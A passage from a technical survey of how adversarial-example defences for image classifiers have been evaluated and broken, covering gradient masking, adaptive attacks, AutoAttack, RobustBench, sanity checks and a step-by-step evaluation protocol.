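One of the nine defences randomly resized each photograph and padded it with zeros before classification. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and wrote that covering many more would be "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to zero without having to cover them all, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

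Defences that use long chains of computation require a different attack. Defense-GAN, for instance, uses a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) to replace each input with the closest image the model can produce. An attacker can avoid the chain by searching only among images the model can produce, because a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. Such adversarial examples exist for MNIST, so the idea behind Defense-GAN offers no robustness. But the actual replacement step is imperfect and changed even these images, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time, their only partial break of a defence.

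The variant of adversarial training that survived the audit also encouraged similar logits on clean and altered images. It survived because its designers had tested it properly and reported its weakness accurately. They claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Designers soon learned to run adaptive attacks themselves. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from the three main machine-learning conferences, taking only one where several shared an idea. They reported on every defence they chose and beat all thirteen. They also contacted the designers, who agreed in twelve cases that the attacks worked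 and didn't reply in the other.

Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers'. They describe six recurring themes and mark which ones each defence illustrates.

| Theme | What the attacker does | Defences |
|---|---|---|
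| Attack the whole defence | Includes every component in the gradient, especially any preprocessing | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter | Aims only at the one or two components that decide the outcome | 6 |
| Choose an easier objective | Tries one wrong class at a time, or imitates an image from another class | 6 |
| Use a consistent loss | Makes sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack | 5 |
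| Optimise in other ways | Uses more steps, more restarts or attacks that need no gradient | 5 |
| Train against a strong attack | Checks whether a weak attack during adversarial training left the network exposed | 3 |

One defence compressed MNIST digits before classifying them. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could alter 55 pixels, but they had made their adversarial examples for the unprotected network. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence simply by including the compression step when they computed the gradient. Their attack had to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defence.

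A classifier built from generative models scored each class using four terms, only one of which varied much between classes. An attack on that term reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the classifier had looked much harder to attack because it also used three networks and a lot of randomness.

An easier objective helped against a detector that added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits shifted too much. PGD tends to produce images that stand out because the network classifies them with unusual confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images that stand out because they are unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. This reduced the detection rate from the 71% reported by the detector's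 designers to 17%. Also averaging the objective over the noise reduced it to zero.

No theme applied to all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. They added that the techniques behind these defences may still have merit, since another version might work. Adversarial training is a precedent. It revived an idea that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

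### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose, while most defences that mask them do so by accident. An ordinary network layer typically sets its negative values to zero and passes on the rest, but here each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the others to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence's reported accuracy under attack was 13.1%, or 50.0% when combined with adversarial training.

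Tramèr and colleagues began with PGD, using 400 steps where the designers had used at most 40. The loss swung wildly, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. A plot of the network's output near a clean image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the stretch the image is on. Finding the overall slope requires comparing outputs at points farther apart, just as a staircase climbs even though each step is flat.

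The attacker can do this by smoothing the loss, that is, by averaging it over random noise δ added to the image. A standard identity gives the slope of the smoothed loss from loss values alone:

∇ₓ E[L(x + δ)] = E[ (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) · δ ] / (2σ²)

where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Tramèr and colleagues estimated an average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations per step, with σ equal to the budget, and took 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the plain network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The second figure is the more damaging, because adversarial training without k-winners-take-all keeps nearly half the images safe. Masked gradients had presumably hidden the worst inputs from the training attack as well.

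This attack uses about two million perturbations per image. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a longer search does not make a defence more robust, for example when adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one.

The designers had also tried adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of the network, and described this as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues replied that such attacks are often weak, and that the best of them typically succeed less than half the time. These attacks can therefore seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

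### Error-correcting codes

One of the thirteen defences classified images using error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if a few bits arrive wrong. Each class gets a codeword of ones and zeros, a separate network predicts each bit, and the system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. Each network learns a different grouping of the classes, so the designers hoped that an image that fooled one would not fool the others. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

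The designers also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which can't be right. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every photograph into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. The designers cited the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues took the results as evidence of masking, because accuracy had not fallen far enough.

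The fault was numerical. The code passed each network's output, z, through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. In exact arithmetic this chain has a nonzero slope, but 32-bit rounding affects the sigmoid just as it affects a very confident softmax. Once z exceeds about 17, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 and the calculated slope is zero.

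Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the extra logarithm, which made the arithmetic unstable, and switched to the margin loss. These changes caused most of the fall in accuracy, taking it below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and accepted any successful image along the way instead of checking only the last one. Those 45 runs per image brought accuracy below 5%.

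### Defences that adapt at test time

All the attacks so far depend on knowing how the network will respond to a given input, and a defence might make that response harder to predict by behaving differently for every image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that run an optimisation before each answer, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Seven of the nine used a second network for this. The attacker knew everything except the state of the random number generator.

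The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Model alone" is the underlying network's accuracy under attack without the defence, and the last column shows how much longer each prediction takes with the defence.

| What the defence does for each image | Reported | Re-attacked | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in a late layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
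| Corrects the values inside each layer (at 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes answers on two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans the image using a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Lowers a detector's suspicion | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
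| Restores structure learned from clean images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

(The 34.5% is Croce and colleagues' own repeat of the designers' test. The designers had reported 50%.)

Four of the defences had lower accuracy under attack than the model they were supposed to protect. Three of those gaps are two points or less, mostly measured on 1,000 test images, which is too little to show that the defence does harm. The noise-removing defence raised an unprotected network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, but it made each answer 176 times slower. Adversarial training does better without that slowdown.

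The defence that raises a network's confidence in its first answer is the clearest case of masking. It doesn't change the answer, apart from rare rounding effects, so the decision boundary stays where it was. Croce and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the final label. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

Attacking the defence that compares two altered copies of an image required a new form of BPDA. The designers had tested the defence with a one-step attack on the unprotected network. The defence cleans an image through a series of small changes, and BPDA usually takes the gradient only at the final, cleaned image. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes the whole series towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

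They also found a simple mistake in several of the original tests. The designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying network, then tested the defended network on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of these supposedly adversarial images were clean. A failed attempt that nearly fooled the underlying network might well have fooled the defended one. For the defence that restores learned structure, using an attack that always returned its best attempt lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9%, even without an adaptive attack.

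### Sabre

Researchers have kept attacking individual defences since then. For example, *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) targets networks with extra "dummy" classes. Two disputes from 2024 deserve more detail because the defences' designers replied in both.

The first concerns Sabre, which cleans each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it, and which was accepted at a leading computer-security conference in 2024. Its designers reported that at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, against 29% for the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that they also claimed about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the grey-square argument applies. The designers replied that the argument is sound in theory but doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will find such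 an image. That is true, but it means their attacks were too weak to support the 93% claim.

Carlini broke Sabre four times between May and June 2024, each time with a tiny change to the code:

1. The test code applied BPDA to the cleaning step, although that step already had a usable gradient. BPDA had replaced a good gradient with a bad one. Without it, accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.
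2. The designers added a step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not mentioned, and said they had always intended it. They had tried to give the rounding a slope, but the slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere and led attackers away from adversarial examples. Carlini applied BPDA to this step and succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with their code.
3. The designers released their own CIFAR-10 model with a different rounding step, and PGD left it at about 90% accuracy. Carlini left the rounding out while making the adversarial examples and put it back for the final test. Accuracy fell to 0%.
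4. The designers took out all the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The second break was less complete on MNIST, where the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Rounding every pixel to black or white gives handwritten digits some protection. But earlier work had reported a 13% attack success rate against rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre didn't seem to help.

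Sabre's designers said they had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that designing an attack against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. Carlini answered that if robustness to a fixed list of attacks were enough, hundreds of papers would already have succeeded. He also sent the designers the adversarial examples from the fourth break, and says they were unwilling to check them.

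### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The attackers had more difficulty in the other dispute. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from many layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all that class's scores. It then takes the third-highest score for each class, so that one very confident layer can't decide the result. The defence looked promising because attacks on it produced recognisable pictures. An attacker who started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" got something with cat-like features, as happens with networks that really are robust.

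The first re-attack on multi-resolution self-ensembles reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this result to an error in how the attack applied its 8/255 limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected version. They now save the adversarial examples and evaluate them with a separate program.

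The corrected attack still removed most of the defence's measured robustness. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. They then made adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax. These examples lowered the real defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and the margin loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. They used only 100 test images for each dataset, so these figures could easily be several points off, but the falls are much larger than that.

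Fort reported that a stronger version of the defence, using all 54 layers of the network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that stayed within the budget. He called the figure preliminary. It is again an upper bound, because it comes from the defender's own attack.

Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count. One had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain". When he showed both images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people agreed with the network. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, some of the answers counted as errors are not errors. However, two images and a short list of labels are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like anything. About half of the CIFAR-10 images would have to be ambiguous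 in this way to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

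## Standard attack suites and checks on the strength of an attack

Building an attack for a particular defence takes skill and time. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing any settings, and they proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence. Other researchers have studied how to tell whether a failed attack was strong enough for its failure to count as evidence that the defence works.

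### Inside AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses PGD's step size automatically. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps, often well below the highest value the attack could achieve.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of the budget to the other. In a run of 100 steps it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a review if either of these holds:

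- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the best loss has not improved since.

At ε = 8/255, for example, the step size drops from 16/255 to 8/255 unless at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. After each cut, the search resumes from the best image so far. The larger early steps explore widely, and the smaller later ones make finer adjustments. For momentum, each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

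One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, and the numerator is the ordinary margin. If the correct class has logit 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. If a defender multiplies every logit by 100, the margin grows from 2 to 200, but the DLR is −200/400, which is still −0.5. The same scaling would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR that pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.

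Rescaling does little harm to the plain margin loss either. Under the max-norm, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, and a constant factor doesn't change the signs unless the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to represent. The DLR loss was still the safer choice in practice, because the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher on some networks and never more than 5 points lower. If a layer has no usable gradient, neither loss helps, and an attacker still needs to approximate the backward pass.

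The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.0%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss brought the average down to 48.5%.

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the misclassified image nearest to the original, rather than any misclassified image within the budget ε. It treats the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class as flat near the current image, and moves the image towards that boundary while limiting its distance from the original. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine wrong classes and counts a success if the misclassified image is within ε of the original.

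The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on four CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Network | Reported by designers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
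|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Gradients almost all zero until rescaled | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Picks the nearest fixed reference point | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the last network, FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on clean images, while the attack without gradients lowered it the most. Every attack in the suite does badly on at least one network, though the DLR version was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

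Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published defences. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which the original testers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

For defences that use randomness, they averaged each gradient over 20 draws. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can undo the misclassification.

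### Counting the worst attack on each image

The "all four" column can be lower than any single attack's result because different attacks fool the network on different images. Suppose that a tester runs three attacks on ten images, all of which the network classifies correctly when they are clean:

| Attack | Images that fool the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
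| C | 1, 7 | 80% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over images. An attacker who knows the network can try all three attacks on each image and use whichever works, so only images 8, 9 and 10 are safe. Reporting only the best single attack would make the network appear to keep 60% accuracy. Attack C looks the weakest, but it is the only one that breaks image 7.

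When the four attacks succeed on the same inputs, as on Mądry and colleagues' network, combining them lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack does. On another of the 49 networks, accuracy was 29.1% under the best single attack and 26.9% under all four.

Randomised defences need more careful testing because their answers vary from run to run, so a tester who repeats the test often enough may see an error on almost any image by luck. For these defences, AutoAttack selects the attack that does best on each image on average over five runs.

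### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020. It ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The usual max-norm budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

An entry must meet three conditions. Its gradients with respect to the image must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same answer for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation while classifying. These conditions exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing, Defense-GAN and defences that adapt to each image at test time. AutoAttack is least reliable on such defences, so their exclusion is little evidence of whether they work. Admission doesn't guarantee that a defence works either, because a very confident network can meet all three conditions and still mask its gradients.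 The maintainers also accept lower figures from stronger attacks that other people have run on an entry.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists the top networks on the leaderboard in June 2026 as one by Bartoldson and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and one by Xu and colleagues for ImageNet. Under Wang's lighter version of the leaderboard's test, accuracy fell from 93.7% on clean images to 74.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 78.5% to 58.3% on ImageNet. Wang's figures run about half a point above the leaderboard's, which suggests official scores near 73.6% and 57.8%.

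Both leaders use adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 leader scores almost 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network under nearly the same test, though training it took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. An attacker can still fool it on about one photograph in four.

### What a fixed suite misses

AutoAttack dates from 2020 and isn't tailored to any later defence. It has no term for a detector and no way to identify which part of a complicated system decides the answer. The k-winners-take-all network in the table kept 18.5% accuracy under all four of AutoAttack's attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack broke such networks almost completely. Ensemble Everything Everywhere also lost most of the accuracy it had kept under AutoAttack once attackers designed an attack for it. In both cases AutoAttack found many errors, but most of the inputs it failed to break were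 still vulnerable.

Testers also shorten the suite to save computing time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images per network, which at an accuracy near 50% gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way from sampling alone. Wang dropped FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The argument for fewer steps, that most vulnerable images fail early, is reasonable, and the half-point difference from the leaderboard suggests that the cut made little difference on the existing networks.

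It is less clear that the shortcuts are harmless for Wang's own defence, which adds a new final layer to such networks. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, this layer raised accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 76.4%. The layer's abrupt choices obstruct gradients, so Wang attacked two smoother stand-ins, tested the resulting images on the real defence, and also ran Square Attack on it directly. The original networks were attacked directly with gradients, so some of the 2.3-point gain may be errors that attacks on the stand-ins failed to find. On CIFAR-100, the smallest gain was 0.4 points, or ten images out of 2,500.

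A leaderboard score also measures accuracy at only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the nearest misclassified input to each image. The distances to these inputs give the accuracy at every budget. For example, if the distances for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 14 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy is 50% at a budget of 8 and 25% at a budget of 12.

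No single minimum-norm attack is best for every image, so researchers built ensembles. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added whichever attack, restart or extra steps improved the curve most per additional query (a forward or backward pass through the network). They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network.

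At 12,000 queries, the ensembles came closer than AutoAttack to the best known max-norm curve on 10 of the 13 test networks. At the standard max-norm budget, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. At the standard L2 budget, they matched or beat it on all 13.

Their stronger evidence concerns rankings. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. The CIFAR-10 network that was most robust under the max-norm fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms. Under the max-norm, however, only one pair of networks changed order beyond the standard budget.

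"Best known" means the lowest curve that all the attacks in their pool produce together. These attacks all use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients. An ensemble can score 99% against the pool and still be far from the network's true robustness. For a new defence, the curve is a useful addition to AutoAttack, but the test must still include Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

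### Sanity checks on an attack

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 that collects errors from failed evaluations. They warned that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of them. Several items compare results whose order is known in advance:

- An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one step.
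- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful.
- An attack with full knowledge should beat random noise, attacks without gradients, and images made on another model.
- Doubling the number of steps should not find many more errors.
- The same attack code should break an undefended network, or a defence that others have already broken.

If a comparison gives the opposite of the expected result, the attack has a fault. These comparisons are useful because they can reveal faults even though the network's true robustness is unknown.

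If an attack can change each pixel by up to 128/255, it can turn every photograph into the same grey square, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. With no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing to find errors that must exist.

**Attacks without gradients.** Square Attack uses random search and lacks the information in the gradient, so it should rarely succeed where PGD fails. When it does, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence of gradient masking. The tester should then distrust the gradient attack and look for a better one, though the defence may still provide some robustness. Square Attack matched or beat the gradient attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including Mądry and colleagues' network, which still kept 88.5% accuracy under the full suite.

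**More steps and restarts.** A tester can keep doubling the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Accuracy can also level off because PGD's step size is badly chosen, so the tester should repeat the test with several step sizes and losses. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a related failure of the margin loss. If the gradient of the correct class's logit is much larger than that of the best wrong logit, the larger gradient dominates and can send the search in a poor direction. The remedy is to attack the two logits separately and check whether either attack succeeds more often than the margin-loss attack.

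Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several of these checks side by side on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy at 8/255, except in the "no limit" column. The SPSA attack estimates slopes from loss values alone. The last column gives the average similarity between the perturbations of successive PGD steps, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

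| Network | One step | PGD | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.04 |
| Trained against PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 39% | 27.5% | 0.59 |
| Trained against one large step | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1% | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 41% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67% | 39.0% | 0.31 |
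| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73% | 39.0% | 0.30 |

Masking can make a network more accurate under attack than on clean images. The network trained against one large step had 71% accuracy on clean images. When Gomes doubled the one-step attack's budget to 16/255, its accuracy rose to 88.5%, but PGD reduced it to zero.

Feature scattering, a form of adversarial training, is more worrying. Unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, as it should, and SPSA outperformed PGD by at most half a point. A tester who relied on these two checks would have accepted the 67.5% accuracy figure, which was 28.5 points too high.

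Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, traced this failure to label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability below 1. They adversarially trained a network with a one-step attack from a large random start. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was about 0% without smoothing and about 75% when the target probability for the correct class was 0.25. The effect was much smaller when they used ten attack steps during training. To fix the problem, they use a second network without masked gradients to guide the attack's direction. They also observe that feature scattering generally passes the standard checks for masking.

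### Measuring whether the search has finished

Some measures look at the search itself instead of its success rate. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) defines a first-order stationarity measure, which estimates how much more the attacker could raise the loss by following the current slope. For a per-pixel budget it is

c(x_k) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x_k − x, g⟩

where x is the original image, x_k the altered image after k steps, and g the gradient of the loss at x_k. The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The first term is the largest rise that the slope allows anywhere in the budget, measured from the original image, and the second is the part that the current change already uses.

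For example, a hypothetical image has three pixel values, a budget of 8, and slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The first term is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. If the attack has moved the three values by +8, −8 and +8, the second term is also 6.4 and the measure is zero. If it has moved the third value by −2 instead, the second term is 5.4 and the measure is 1.0, because that value could still move 10 units at a slope of 0.1.

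The measure is never negative, and a smaller value means that the search is closer to finishing. A clearly positive value on an image that survived the attack is a reason to run more steps or change the step size. A value of zero can mean either that every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has reached the correct edge of the budget, or that the gradient itself is zero. For example, if a network is so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the measure is zero before PGD has moved at all. A tester should therefore also record ‖g‖₁ to tell the two cases apart.

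The value grows with the scale of the loss, so dividing it by ε‖g‖₁ makes networks easier to compare. The formula also ignores the valid pixel range, so a black pixel counts as unfinished if the slope points towards darker values, even though it can't get any darker.

Even if the gradient is truly zero, this shows only that the attack cannot improve by following the gradient from that point. The loss may be higher elsewhere within the perturbation budget, so restarts are still necessary.

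Step-wise gradient similarity compares the gradients at successive steps:

s_k = ⟨g_k, g_{k+1}⟩ / ( ‖g_k‖₂ · ‖g_{k+1}‖₂ )

The tester averages this over steps and images. A value near 1 means that the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a value near 0 means that its direction at one step is almost unrelated to its direction at the next, and a negative value means that the search is going back and forth. The two measures are connected, because if the gradient never changed direction, PGD would reach the edge of the budget in every pixel and the stationarity measure would be zero. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) proves this link for a one-pixel input. It studies networks that looked more robust than they were after training with TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and altered images.

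Low similarity alone doesn't show that a defence is fake. In Gomes's table, the undefended network has the lowest similarity, yet PGD broke it completely. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a trusted network with the same architecture for comparison.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, makes a similar argument from complete records of PGD runs on a small network that classifies clothing images. The paper compares two copies of the network, one trained against a budget of 0.1 and the other against 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Gradient similarity at the first step was 0.76 for the first copy and 0.20 for the second, but under attack at a budget of 0.2, the first kept 8.4% accuracy and the second 68.2%. Durgule also reports that the two copies' loss curves looked almost the same, and concludes that smooth curves do not measure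 robustness.

The loss curves are weak evidence, because Durgule recorded them at a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the two copies kept 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so their curves ought to look similar. The low gradient similarity is more interesting, but it could mean that the PGD attack used to measure accuracy, with 20 steps and three restarts, missed adversarial examples for the second copy and overestimated its robustness. Running AutoAttack would have helped to settle this.

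### Tests of the whole evaluation

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Maura Pintor and colleagues (2021) proposed six automatic indicators of common faults in attacks. They flag missing gradients, predictions that vary between runs, successful images that the attack found but didn't return, and searches that stopped while the loss was still improving. They also flag attacks that fool the model used to make the images but not the real defence, and attacks that fail even with an unlimited budget. Each indicator comes with a suggested fix, which makes it more useful than a bare score, but the six cover only known kinds of failure.

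*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) proposes a binarisation test, which tries an attack on a problem whose answer the tester already knows. For a given image, the tester keeps the defended network's features and replaces its final layer with a new one that separates two classes. One class contains the clean image and random variations of it within the budget. The other contains at least one image near the edge of the budget but still inside it. The modified network is therefore guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, and a sound attack should find it.

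The tester repeats this for many images and counts how often the attack succeeds. For 11 of 13 published defences, the designers' original attacks failed the test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed. A low success rate is therefore good evidence that an attack is weak. A high rate is weaker evidence that the attack is strong, because the two-class problem may be easier than the original one. The tester should at least check that random guessing doesn't also solve the two-class problem.

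### A protocol

A tester who wants a credible figure for a new defence could proceed in this order:

1. **Fix the claim.** State the budget, the norm and what the attacker knows. Freeze the weights and code, and publish both.
2. **Measure the complete system on clean images.** For a detector, include the share of clean images it rejects.
3. **Test the attack code.** Run it on an undefended network with the same architecture, where accuracy should fall to nearly zero.
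4. **Run AutoAttack without shortcuts.** Use its setting for random defences where necessary. If computing time forces a smaller sample, choose the images in advance and report the sampling error.
5. **Design an adaptive attack.** List every component, find the ones that decide the answer, and make sure that useful gradients pass through them. Average over any randomness, and try several losses and every wrong class.
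6. **Push the attack until it stops improving.** Double the steps and restarts, and vary the step size. For images that survive, record the stationarity measure together with the size of the gradient.
7. **Look for weaker attacks that win.** Run Square Attack, random noise and images made on a similar model. Examine each image that one of these breaks and the adaptive attack doesn't.
8. **Increase the budget.** Plot accuracy from a budget of zero until it reaches zero.
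9. **Run the binarisation test** with the adaptive attack from step 5. If this or any earlier check fails, return to step 5.
10. **Count the worst result for each image over all the attacks.** Save the altered images, and use a separate program to confirm that they stay within the budget and that the complete defence misclassifies them.
11. **Ask someone else to attack it.** Give them the saved images as a starting point, and report the lowest accuracy that anyone obtains as an upper bound.

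## Experiments on penalties that tie clean and perturbed outputs together

A change too small for a person to notice shouldn't change a network's output much. Many regularisers are meant to ensure this directly, by penalising differences during training between the network's outputs on an altered image and on the clean original. The useful evidence on whether they work comes from strong attacks on the trained network and from comparisons with networks trained the same way without the penalty.

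### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

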